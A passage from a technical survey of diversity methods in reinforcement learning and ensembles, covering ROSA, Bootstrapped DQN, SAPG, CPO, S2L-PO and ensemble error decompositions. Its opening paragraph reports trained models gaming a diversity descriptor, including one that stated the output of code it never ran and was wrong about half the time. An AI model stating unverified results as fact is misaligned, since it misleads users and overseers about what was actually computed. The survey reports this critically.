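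Some of the new habits were counterproductive. One Qwen3 member added Python code to 92% of its solutions and, although it couldn't run the code, stated what it would print. The stated output was right only about half the time. One Granite member sometimes repeated the same check several times. Both habits score well on the descriptor, which counts code and phrases such as "let me double-check" without testing whether they help.

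### Several rewards instead of one

ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), GX-Chen and colleagues' own proposal, replaces the diversity score with uncertainty about the reward. Someone specifies a distribution $\rho$ over reward functions, for instance because different users want different answers. Training draws $n$ actions from the policy, finds the best of them under each reward function, and averages these best scores:

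$$J=\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\Big[\max_i R(Y_i)\Big].$$

Suppose one user wants A and another wants B, and either is equally likely to ask. A policy that chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise satisfies the user half the time, whatever $p$ is, so ordinary training has no reason to keep both. With two draws, the ROSA score is

$$J=\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]+\tfrac12\big[1-p^2\big]=\tfrac12+p(1-p).$$

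Suppose a policy samples two actions and is scored by the better one, averaged over two reward functions. One function gives 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and the other does the reverse. A policy that always chooses A averages 0.5, because the second A adds nothing to the first. A policy that chooses A and B equally often averages 0.75, because half of its pairs contain both actions. During training, an action gets credit for a reward function only if the best score under that function would fall without the action.

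The same reasoning applies to $m$ equally likely reward functions, each satisfied by a different single action. If $p_i$ is the probability of the action that satisfies function $i$, the score is $\frac1m\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big]$. For any $n\ge2$, raising $p_i$ adds less to the score the larger $p_i$ already is, so the unique best policy gives each of these actions probability $1/m$.

If the reward functions are not equally likely, the best policy also depends on the number of draws, $n$, and its mixture of actions need not match the functions' probabilities. With two functions of probability 0.8 and 0.2, the policy chooses the first function's action 80% of the time for two draws, but only 55% of the time for eight. With three functions of probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and two draws, it never chooses the least likely function's action.

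In these settings, replacing an action that no reward function favours with one that some function favours always raises the ROSA score, but does not always raise the score with the multiplied bonus. ROSA can still give a higher score to a policy with a lower mean reward. With four draws, a policy that chooses A and B 40% of the time each and a useless action otherwise scores 0.87, while "always A" scores 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues say ROSA ranks imperfect policies correctly, but that is true only if one accepts covering several rewards as the goal.

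ROSA makes one policy's behaviour more varied rather than creating separate ensemble members. Like the coin-flip policy in the corridors, the trained policy can reach several answers but can't be made to repeat a chosen one. The analysis also covers only single-step decisions, with a language model's whole answer counted as one action. It doesn't cover tasks such as a robot having to commit to a route over many steps.

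GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and four reward functions, each rewarding only correct answers within a certain range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. The variety can be shallow here too. For one short calculation, the trained model gave answers of 196 and 4,245 characters, and the longer one repeated the solution several times between general remarks about complex numbers.

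Another test used eight automatic judges, only some of which had access to the right answer. ROSA-trained models were more accurate than those trained on the average verdict or on more pessimistic combinations. In this case, covering several rewards protected the model against errors in them.

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, also score sets of samples from one policy, but they keep a single reward and an explicit measure of diversity. They multiply the mean return of a set of trajectories by the share of trajectories that differ, which is 0 if they are all alike. Every trajectory in the set receives the same learning signal, so a failed attempt becomes more likely if it belongs to a varied set that does well overall. This can preserve approaches that don't work yet, including some that never will. In the three-action example, with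 sets of four, the best policy under this objective chooses the useless action about 10% of the time.

Hamid and colleagues tested the objective in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions across several rooms. They counted two trajectories as different if the agent visited different sets of rooms. When the task was to go to an object, the agent succeeded in 80% of episodes, compared with 73% for REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and 46% for PPO. On a task with sequences of instructions, it did no better than REINFORCE with an exploration bonus. The clearest gain was on the hardest task, where the agent solved around 15% more of the problems than the comparison methods when given up to 160 tries at each. The method compares sets of trajectories that start from the same point, so it has to restart the environment in states the agent has already visited.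 This is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot.

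## Does a diverse ensemble explore better?

Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent doesn't yet know. Many algorithms explore by adding a little randomness at each step. Under a common rule, $\epsilon$-greedy, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. This works well when a single unusual action reveals something useful, but poorly when the agent needs many in a row.

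### Following one member for a whole episode

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the exploration problem with a chain of $N$ states. The agent starts near the left end, which has a small reward, and a much larger reward lies at the right end. Each episode lasts $N+9$ steps, so the agent has to head right with hardly any detours. An agent that explores one step at a time needs at least $99+2^{N-11}$ episodes on average to learn to do this. That is about 600 episodes for a chain of 20 states and 524,000 for a chain of 30.

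Bootstrapped DQN builds on DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a neural network on stored experience to estimate the value of each action. Bootstrapped DQN keeps several sets of these estimates, and each set defines an ensemble member that takes the action with the highest estimated value. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one member at random and follows it until the episode ends.

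Members can learn to explore further without starting out with the policy "always right", which would be extremely unlikely on a long chain. Suppose the agent has reached the 15th of 30 states and never gone further. The members have no data on moving right from there, so their estimates depend on their random initial weights, and one of them may be too high. DQN updates the value of each state from the estimated value of the next, so this overestimate gradually spreads back to the start of the chain. The next time the algorithm draws that member, the agent walks straight to the 15th state and beyond.

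Osband and colleagues also tried drawing a new member of the same kind of network at every step, and taking a majority vote of the members. Neither method could learn long chains. Changing members at every step keeps the agent from following one member's policy, and a vote overrules a single member with an optimistic estimate. This kind of exploration therefore requires both different value estimates and an agent that acts on one of them for long enough.

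Bootstrapped DQN worked about as well when every member learned from all the data as when each learned from its own random bootstrap sample. Osband and colleagues suggest that random initial weights make the members differ, and that they stay different because each updates its values from its own earlier estimates.

On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN with ten members reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, although its peak performance was roughly similar. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN found no reward in 200 million. However, it did not learn properly from this success.

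### The cost of sharing data

When ten members take turns acting and share all their data equally, 90% of the data each member learns from is off-policy, so it corrects mistakes more slowly. Suppose one member overestimates the value of opening a door that the other nine avoid. A single agent with this mistake would open the door in its next episode and discover the error. The ensemble member has to wait for its turn, which comes once in ten episodes on average.

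Lin and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance "the curse of diversity". To measure it on 55 Atari games, they compared Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, with a ten-member Bootstrapped DQN. On four simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, they compared SAC with a ten-member version of it. The members had separate networks, each the same size as the single agent's. The ensemble as a whole gathered as much experience as the single agent, and every member could learn from all of it.

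They tested each trained ensemble in two ways. They measured individual performance by drawing one member at random for each episode, and aggregated performance by combining the members' actions through voting or averaging.

Individual members did worse than the single agent in most of the Atari games and on three of the four robots. Aggregation made up for this loss in many cases, but not all. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its members did significantly worse on their own. So most of the ensemble's advantage in those games came from voting rather than better exploration. Earlier studies often reported only the aggregated result, which hid the members' weaker performance.

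The size of the effect on the robots depends partly on the set-up. Lin and colleagues kept only the latest 200,000 steps of experience instead of the usual million, because the effect was easier to see with a smaller store. The ensembles also took more computation. On Atari, a run took about 3.5 days with ten separate networks and two days with one.

### An active and a passive agent

Poor individual performance could have several causes, so Lin and colleagues tested the effect of off-policy data by training two Double DQN agents on identical batches from a shared store. The active agent gathered 90% of the data in the store, and the passive agent the other 10%.

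Each algorithm can be seen as an ensemble of ten members that each gather a tenth of the data:

| Algorithm | Equivalent ensemble |
|---|---|
| Double DQN | Ten identical members |
| Active and passive agents | Nine copies of the active agent and one passive agent |
| Bootstrapped DQN | Ten different members |

The passive agent performed significantly worse than the active one. Both had learned from the same data, so differences in coverage (the range of states and actions in the data) can't explain the gap. The agents differed in how much of that data they had gathered themselves. The gap was about as large as the one between Double DQN and the individual members of Bootstrapped DQN, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. Learning mostly from another agent's data is therefore enough to cause a loss of this size.

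The experiment keeps coverage the same, so it doesn't show whether wider coverage helps. Lin and colleagues infer from indirect evidence that it was probably very helpful in Bootstrapped DQN. Individual members of that ensemble did better than the passive agent, although both gathered only 10% of their own training data. The rest came from nine different policies for each member, but from only one for the passive agent.

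Another possible explanation is that members of an ensemble improve at similar rates, so their data may be more relevant to one another even if it covers no more states overall. The active agent, by contrast, soon becomes much better than the passive one, so most of the shared data comes from states that a skilled player reaches. A passive agent that keeps losing early in the game gets little data about the situations it faces.

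### Attempts to reduce the loss

Several obvious remedies had limited success. A larger store of experience reduced the gap between individual members and the single agent on the Humanoid and Walker robots, but not on Ant. In four Atari games, the gap remained except in Amidar, where the larger store made the single agent much worse.

Lin and colleagues also drew at least half of each member's training examples from its own episodes, but this didn't help. This suggests that the problem is how little distinct experience each member gathers itself, since repeating examples adds no new information. Switching the acting member at every step instead of every episode didn't help either, because each member still gathered the same share of the data.

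Using fewer members or sharing more network layers improved individual performance but lowered the vote entropy and reduced the benefit of voting. In these tests, then, ensembles with higher diversity scores had worse individual members but gained more from voting.

Lin and colleagues' own remedy, CERL (Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning), tries to make members better at learning from one another's data. Each member gets extra outputs that predict the other members' values. If $Q_i^j$ is member $i$'s prediction of member $j$'s values, the update is

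$$Q_i^j(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,\bar Q_j^j(s',a_j'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a_j'$ is the action member $j$ would take there, and the bar marks a copy of the network that changes more slowly. Member $i$ still acts only on its own values, $Q_i^i$. But its inner layers have to represent whatever is useful for predicting all ten sets of values, which may help it judge actions that it has rarely tried itself.

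On Humanoid, CERL cut the gap between the single agent and individual members from about 3,000 points to about 500. With aggregation, it performed best in both the Atari games and the robot tasks. It added at most 5% more network weights, and adding the same number without CERL had almost no effect. Two other methods for improving the network's inner layers gave no clear benefit. CERL thus reduces the performance lost when members learn from one another, but its success doesn't show that they explored better.

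### One leader and several followers

Another approach lets only one member learn from the others. *SAPG* (Singla, Agarwal and Pathak, 2024) develops this idea for simulators that run thousands of copies of an environment at once. PPO draws each motor command from a normal distribution, so most copies receive something close to the average command. Beyond a certain number of copies, the extra data is largely repetitive, and performance stops improving.

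SAPG (Split and Aggregate Policy Gradients) divides 24,576 copies of the environment equally among a leader and five followers. The followers learn only from their own data. The leader learns from its own data and an equally large sample of theirs, so half of its training data is off-policy. If it used all of the followers' data, five sixths would be. The six policies share most of their network, but each has a small set of its own weights.

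Singla and colleagues tested both parts of this design. When every policy learned from all the others, performance was significantly worse on all the tasks. They suggest that the policies became too similar, but every policy was also learning from off-policy data, which could also have contributed. When the leader used all the followers' data, it did much worse on two tasks with a robot hand. On a harder task, it learned faster at first but ended with lower performance.

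The SAPG paper tested whether SAPG explored more widely than PPO by trying to compress the states each method visited during training. SAPG's states were harder to compress, which indicates more variety. But greater success can also produce more variety. A robot hand that has learned to pick up and turn an object will visit many states that it could not reach without lifting the object.

### Keeping the followers close

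A follower in SAPG can drift so far from the leader that its data becomes almost useless. Coupled Policy Optimization (CPO), from Shitanda and colleagues, reduces this drift. Each follower learns from its own data and also learns to imitate the leader's actions, with more weight on those that the follower's own value estimates favour. The imitation objective is derived from a limit on the KL divergence between follower and leader, but in practice CPO uses a fixed setting to control how strongly it keeps followers close, rather than enforcing the limit strictly.

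The argument for CPO starts with the ratio by which the leader weights each of a follower's actions. In a given state, this is $w=L(a)/F(a)$, where $L(a)$ and $F(a)$ are the probabilities that the leader and the follower give to action $a$. On average, the ratio differs from 1 by

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim F}\,|1-w|=\sum_a F(a)\left|1-\frac{L(a)}{F(a)}\right|=\sum_a|F(a)-L(a)|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(F\,\|\,L)}.$$

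The sum is twice the total variation between the policies, and the last step follows from Pinsker's inequality. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small average deviation. For example, if the leader goes left 90% of the time and the follower 80%, the average deviation is 0.2 and the bound is 0.30.

Shitanda and colleagues then connect this deviation to the effective sample size. As a share of the actual sample size, it is approximately

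$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(w)},\qquad\text{where}\quad \mathrm{Var}(w)\ge\big(\mathbb{E}|1-w|\big)^2.$$

A large average deviation always lowers the effective sample size because it makes the variance large, but a small one doesn't guarantee a large effective sample size. A few very large weights can increase the variance without changing the average deviation much. Suppose the leader goes right 1% of the time and the follower only 0.001% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.01 and the average deviation is 0.02, but the effective sample size is only 9% of the actual sample size. In the earlier example with 90% and 80%, the average deviation is ten times as large, yet the effective sample size is 94% of the actual sample size.

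This can also happen with motor commands drawn from normal distributions. If the two policies have the same mean, the variance of the weights becomes infinite once the leader's standard deviation reaches $\sqrt2$ times the follower's. At that point, the KL divergence is only about 0.1 per motor. So although limiting the KL divergence often helps in practice, it doesn't guarantee that the leader can use the followers' data efficiently.

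Shitanda and colleagues also argue that distant followers make PPO's clipping less accurate. Clipping removes the incentive to move $w$ beyond a fixed range, which they describe as centred on 1 in SAPG. In Singla and colleagues' formula, however, the range is centred on the ratio between the leader's previous policy and the follower's. Clipping therefore limits how far the leader moves in one update, however distant the follower is, so this part of the argument doesn't apply.

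A more basic problem with using effective sample size to measure exploration is that it is 100% when the followers are identical to the leader and discover nothing new. It also ignores differences in the states visited. In the earlier ten-step fork, a leader might go left 90% of the time and a follower 10%. The follower's steps inside the corridors get a weight of 1, so its effective sample size is 58% overall, even though it spends most of its time in the right corridor, where the leader rarely goes. The score doesn't show whether this extra experience is useful or a distraction.

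### Results on robot hands

Shitanda and colleagues compared CPO with SAPG, PPO and population-based training. Population-based training trains several policies with different settings and periodically replaces the worst with altered copies of better ones. In the ShadowHand and AllegroHand tasks, a simulated hand turns a cube, and the scores are returns. In the other tasks, a hand on an arm moves objects, and the scores are successes per episode. The last column gives Singla and colleagues' own results for SAPG, using the better of two settings for each task.

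| Task | PPO | Population-based training | SAPG | CPO | SAPG, original results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowHand | 10,661 | 10,294 | 12,882 | 13,762 | 12,800 |
| AllegroHand | 10,439 | 13,239 | 11,989 | 14,421 | 12,300 |
| Regrasping | 0.8 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| Reorientation | 1.0 | 2.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 38.6 |
| Throw | 15.7 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 23.7 |
| Two-arm reorientation | 1.4 | 26.4 | 5.1 | 35.3 | 28.6 |

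CPO beat SAPG on four tasks, but there was no clear difference on Regrasping or Throw. In Regrasping, SAPG's followers stayed near the leader without any extra constraint, so CPO had little to correct.

The largest gain, on two-arm reorientation, is the least certain. SAPG scored 5.1 in this comparison but 28.6 in the original experiments. One difference is that Shitanda and colleagues gave each policy a single weight of its own, while Singla and colleagues gave each policy 32. CPO's score is seven times SAPG's score in this comparison, but only about 24% higher than SAPG's original score. Population-based training varied so much between runs on this task that its score isn't significantly different from CPO's.

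On ShadowHand, Shitanda and colleagues also measured the effective sample size a quarter of the way through training. It was 2.2% of the actual sample size with SAPG and 76.3% with CPO's weakest tested constraint. Stronger constraints raised it to as much as 94.1%. These runs left out a reward for being distinguishable that the table's CPO runs included for this task, so these figures and the table's come from slightly different versions of the method. Still, a 34-fold increase in effective sample size came with only a 7% increase in return, from 12,882 to 13,762. Most of the extra usable data must have added little to what the leader had already learned.

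The reward for being distinguishable works like DIAYN's, except that the discriminator sees actions as well as states. Removing this reward made little difference on the two hands, and Shitanda and colleagues set it to zero for all the tasks with an arm. At the reward strength that worked best, the discriminator told the six policies apart barely better than chance. It had identified them easily in preliminary experiments with a stronger reward, so it could detect larger differences. Removing the imitation of the leader, however, reduced performance. On the hands, CPO therefore seems to benefit from keeping followers similar, and there is little evidence that they explored distinct regions.

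On two walking tasks, population-based training learned faster than both CPO and SAPG. Shitanda and colleagues suggest that broad exploration can help on simpler tasks. But population-based training also searches for better training settings, so its speed may not be due to the greater freedom of its policies.

### A small language model as the explorer

Exploration in language models can likewise come from randomness at each step or from following a different policy throughout. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, samples several solutions to the same problem, rewards the correct ones, and reinforces solutions that score above the group's average. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from their scores.

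Choosing each token (a word or part of a word) more randomly is one way to get more varied solutions. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* that small deviations can then accumulate until a long argument no longer makes sense. They instead take solutions from a smaller model in the same family, which may approach a problem differently but follows one policy from beginning to end.

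Smaller models are less accurate than larger ones on a single attempt but can catch up over many. On the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competition problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 8 billion once each had at least 32 attempts per problem. Xu and colleagues' method, S2L-PO (Small-to-Large Policy Optimization), therefore begins by training the large model on solutions from a small model, which stays fixed. Over the first half of training, it gradually replaces these solutions with the large model's own.

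| Model trained | Small model | Test | GRPO | S2L-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7B | AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7B | AIME 2025 | 12.1% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7B | MATH-500 | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4B | AIME 2024 | 18.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4B | AIME 2025 | 12.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4B | MATH-500 | 58.7% | 62.7% |

The results have no error bars, and each AIME set contains only 30 problems, so a gain of 8.8 percentage points amounts to fewer than three problems. The consistent improvement across tests and models is stronger evidence than any single figure.

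In the most informative experiment, Xu and colleagues filtered the small model's solutions until they were no more diverse than the large model's. Accuracy with the 8B model then fell to 14.7% on AIME 2024 and 12.0% on AIME 2025, almost the same as with GRPO. So the gain doesn't come just from training on another model's solutions. But filtering may also have removed rare correct solutions, or changed how many groups contained both right and wrong answers. A stricter test would change only the diversity of the solutions and keep the accuracy and the mix of right and wrong answers the same.

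One of the diversity measures, the number of different final answers, partly counts mistakes. Among 64 solutions to an AIME problem, the 1.7B model gave about 37 different final answers on average, compared with 31 for the 8B model. Each problem has only one correct answer, so almost all of these were wrong. The 1.7B model's ability to solve more problems when given many attempts is better evidence of useful variety.

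Off-policy data can also hurt performance here. When Xu and colleagues used only the small model's solutions throughout, the large model improved quickly at first, then stopped improving and eventually got worse. Switching abruptly to the large model's own solutions also worked less well than switching gradually.

Making the large model's token choices more random gave poorer results late in training than S2L-PO did. Xu and colleagues explain this by arguing that extra randomness weakens the correlation between early and late steps of a solution. Their mathematics doesn't establish this, because it only puts an upper limit on the correlation, and that limit rises with randomness. The correlation could therefore grow or shrink.

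### Separating coverage from other effects

A diverse ensemble can beat a single agent because its data covers more, because its members vote, or because training several policies improves learning in some other way. A better test of coverage would give two identical learners the same amount of data. Each would gather 10% itself, and one would get the rest from nine copies of another policy while the other got it from nine different policies. The two groups of policies would need to have similar returns and provide similar effective sample sizes. Testing each learner alone would rule out voting.

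Lin and colleagues come closest to this by comparing the passive agent with individual ensemble members, but they don't match the policies that supplied the data for skill. Hedayatian and colleagues' gain in Seaquest came from a single policy, so voting can't explain it, but it depended on the designers choosing to reward differences in depth.

It would also help to record when each method first reaches important states, separately from its final return. Bootstrapped DQN found the first key in Montezuma's Revenge far sooner than DQN but failed to learn from it, so comparing only final returns would not have shown its better exploration.

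## Are averaged or voted decisions better when the members differ?

Lin and colleagues' Atari ensembles got much of their advantage from voting, which can make up for weak members because some of their mistakes cancel. When an ensemble averages numbers, simple algebra gives the exact gain.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose the right output in some state is a number $y$, such as a steering angle. The $M$ members output $f_1,\dots,f_M$, and the ensemble outputs their average $\bar f$. Each member's error has two parts:

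$$f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2+(\bar f-y)^2+2(\bar f-y)\,\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-\bar f).$$

The last term is zero, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble's error}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-y)^2}_{\text{members' mean error}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{spread}}.$$

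The spread is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, but it can still be larger than the best member's.

More spread does not necessarily mean less ensemble error, because changing the spread usually changes the members' errors too. In the following examples, two members steer a robot that should go straight ahead, at 0 degrees.

| Members' angles | Members' mean error | Spread | Ensemble's error |
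|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and +2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| −8 and +6 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| −8 and +2 | 34 | 25 | 9 |

More spread helps only if the members' mean error rises by less than the spread does. Moving the members from −4 and +2 to −8 and +6 raises both the spread and the mean error by 40, so the ensemble does no better. Moving only the left-steering member, from −4 to −8, raises the spread by 16 but the mean error by 24, so the ensemble gets worse.

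### Mistakes the members share

Averaging removes only the mistakes that differ between members. Suppose the errors of $N$ members average zero over many states, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\big[N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

With ten members and $\sigma^2=1$, the variance of the averaged error is 0.1 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.82 if their correlation is 0.8. Adding members hardly helps in the correlated case, since even a thousand would leave a variance of 0.80. Negative correlation would reduce the variance below 0.1, but ten members cannot all have a correlation below $-1/9$ with one another, the value at which their errors cancel completely.

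Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, report that Tumer and Ghosh derived a formula of the same form for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. The formula applies to the part of the error that the best possible classifier would avoid. The derivation assumes, among other things, that a classifier estimates the probability of each category independently, although these probabilities must add up to 1.

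Two ensembles can have the same spread in their members' outputs but different errors. With a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, ten members have an expected spread of 0.18 and an ensemble error of 0.82. With a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.9, the expected spread is still 0.18, but the ensemble error is 1.82.

### The average of two good actions

Averaging can turn two good actions into a bad one. If one member steers 30 degrees left of an obstacle and another steers 30 degrees right, the averaged action sends the agent straight into it.

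The ambiguity decomposition still holds here. If 30 degrees right is the correct answer, the members' squared errors are 0 and 3,600, with a mean of 1,800. Subtracting the spread of 900 gives an ensemble error of 900. The ensemble's squared error is therefore lower than the members' average, even though both members avoid the obstacle and the ensemble doesn't.

Squared error suits problems with a single right answer, and here there are two. The benefit of averaging depends on the cost being convex, which means that the cost of an average is never more than the average of the costs. A collision cost isn't convex, because it is zero at 30 degrees on either side and high in between.

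A vote between "left", "right" and "straight on" avoids this collision as long as no member votes for "straight on". If two members vote left and one votes right, the robot goes left. But suppose two of seven members vote left, two vote right, and three vote "straight on" because they failed to detect the obstacle. "Straight on" wins, although four of the seven members would have avoided the collision.

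Averaging the members' action probabilities and taking the most probable action can give a different result from voting. Suppose one member gives left 50%, straight on 40% and right 10%, while another gives right 50%, straight on 40% and left 10%. The averages are 30% left, 40% straight on and 30% right, so the ensemble goes straight on, which was neither member's first choice.

### Diversity scores and the accuracy of a vote

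Even when each question has one right answer, a diversity score may not show whether voting will help. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten such scores, all calculated from which members were right or wrong on each item. In one experiment, they listed every possible pattern of answers for three classifiers that each get exactly 18 of 30 items right. Two of these ensembles show the problem:

| Members that are right | Items in ensemble A | Items in ensemble B |
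|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 | 6 |
| Two | 0 | 18 |
| One | 18 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 6 |
| **Items the vote gets right** | **12** | **24** |

Ensembles A and B each have three members, and every member is right on 60% of the 30 items. The majority vote is right on 40% of the items in A and 80% in B. In A, all three members are right whenever the vote is right, and exactly one is right whenever the vote is wrong. In both ensembles, any two members disagree on 12 items and are both wrong on six, so nine of the ten diversity scores are the same for A and B. The exception is coincident failure diversity, which is highest when no more than one member fails on any item.

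Across all 563 ensembles in this experiment, coincident failure diversity had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of the vote, and the other scores had correlations of about 0.5. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values. Kuncheva and Whitaker attribute the weak relationship to differences in how strongly pairs of members depend on each other. When they generated ensembles in which all pairs were about equally dependent, the correlations between the scores and the benefit of voting were between 0.94 and 0.99. Unequal dependence can't be the whole explanation, because all pairs in A and B have the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

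The relationship was weaker still with real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 ensembles to distinguish benign from malignant breast tumours. Each had three simple classifiers that used different measurements. The correlations between the diversity scores and the vote's improvement over the best member were 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value. Two had the wrong sign, meaning the vote improved slightly more in ensembles whose members failed together more often. This may be because weak members left more room for improvement.

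In experiments with nine classifiers on two other data sets, the diversity scores had average correlations with accuracy of 0.08 to 0.30. The double-fault measure, which is the share of items that both members of a pair get wrong, did much better in some cases. Shipp and Kuncheva also found that it was one of only two scores that correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of a majority vote. But it partly measures accuracy itself, since it falls whenever members make fewer mistakes. Kuncheva and Whitaker still think it is sensible to look for classifiers that differ, but doubt that these scores are of much practical use for finding them.

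### When large networks are pushed to disagree

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether training classifiers to disagree improves their combined predictions. They measured diversity as the members' mean loss minus the ensemble's loss. For squared error, this difference is the variance of the members' predictions. They trained nearly 600 ensembles of neural networks, using several methods that reward or penalise disagreement.

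Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of larger ones, such as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Penalising disagreement between large networks usually did no harm and sometimes helped. Abe and colleagues explain that large networks are already confident and correct on most items, so they can disagree on those items only if at least one of them gets worse.

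Training members to differ can raise the ensemble's loss considerably. Suppose two members each give the right category a probability of 0.99. With the usual logarithmic loss, $-\log p$, the members and the ensemble each have a loss of 0.01. If training lowers one member's probability to 0.70, diversity rises by only 0.015 while the members' mean loss rises by 0.173, so the ensemble's loss goes from 0.01 to 0.17.

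Combining different network designs is one way to make members differ without making them worse. Abe and colleagues compared more than 1,000 ensembles drawn from 304 independently trained networks, and found that mixing designs improved performance slightly. Using more powerful networks helped much more, even though their predictions were more similar. By contrast, among ensembles of decision trees, which are much simpler classifiers, the best were the most diverse. The value of diversity therefore depends on how good the members already are.

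### From single answers to sequences of actions

These results carry over to reinforcement learning most directly when each state has one correct output. The ambiguity decomposition then holds in every state, and shared mistakes limit the benefit of averaging as they do for classifiers. Members that learn from the same stored experience are likely to share mistakes, because they saw the same misleading episodes.

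An agent's actions determine which states it meets next, so an ensemble may reach states that none of its members would have reached alone, and where all of them are unreliable. A small average error can also include a serious mistake, because a wrong turn at a fork can matter more than hundreds of slightly inaccurate steps in a corridor.

Voting can even make an ensemble fail at a task that each member would complete alone. Suppose a robot needs a key to open the door at the end of a corridor, and each of three side rooms contains one. Each of the ensemble's three members would enter a different room and walk past the other two. At every room, two of the three therefore vote to walk on, so the robot reaches the door without a key. Vote entropy at each room is nonetheless the highest possible for three members and two actions.

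### Ensembles that imitate one teacher

Averaging is safer if all the members learn the same solution. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) study ensembles made by distillation, in which new networks learn to imitate a trained policy, the teacher. The networks start from different random weights but have the same target in each training state. They may still differ in environments the teacher never trained on, where averaging could help.

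Weltevrede and colleagues prove a limit on how far such an ensemble's return can fall below the best possible return in unseen environments. Let $J^*$ be the best return and $J_N$ the return of an ensemble with $N$ members. With a chosen probability,

$$J^*-J_N\;\le\;\frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\big)}\left(\kappa\,C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The proof has three steps. An infinitely large ensemble that has learned the right actions in the training environments makes an error of at most $\kappa C_1$ in a related unseen state, where $\kappa$ measures how far the unseen environments can be from the nearest training one. Using $N$ members instead adds an error of at most $C_2/\sqrt N$. The fraction in front then converts these action errors into a loss of return. It depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and on how sharply the reward ($L_R$), the next state ($L_T$) and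 the policy's action ($L_\pi$) can change when their inputs change slightly.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The unseen environments must be transformed versions of the training ones, such as rotated copies, and the transformation must leave the best action unchanged. The teacher must be optimal in the training environments, the networks infinitely wide, and each action a single number. The theorem also requires $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)$ to be below 1. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_T=1$, then $L_\pi$ must be below about 0.01, so the policy can hardly react to changes in the state. Obstacles can break this condition because a collision changes the next state abruptly, so the theorem doesn't cover the robot that can pass an obstacle on either side.

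Adding members tightens the limit, but for a fixed number of members, greater differences between them loosen it, because $C_2$ grows with the variance of their outputs in unseen states. Weltevrede and colleagues recommend diversity in the states used for distillation rather than among the members.

They tested the idea on a simulated two-jointed arm that has to move its hand to a goal. The arm's shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the goal, but the networks trained with only two, four or eight evenly spaced shoulder positions. The table gives the mean return over 20 runs with the shoulder at any point on the circle. All the ensembles had returns of about 1.17 in their training positions.

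| Training positions | $\kappa$ | Members | Return in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |

Adding members and adding training positions both helped, as the theorem suggests, but one network trained on eight positions did better than 100 networks trained on four. Averaging many members removes errors specific to each one, but it can't make up for what was missing from all of their data.

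The improvement also appeared in Four Rooms, a grid world that breaks most of the theorem's assumptions. The agent must go through doorways to reach a goal, and it was tested on 200 layouts it had never seen. An ensemble of ten distilled policies did better than a single one, whichever of three data sets they learned from. The best data came from running an exploring policy for up to 50 steps before the teacher took over, so that the teacher demonstrated what to do from unusual places. An ensemble of ten policies distilled from these demonstrations did significantly better than the teacher. Collecting the data took about 12% as many environment steps as training the teacher.

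### Voting on rewards for a language model

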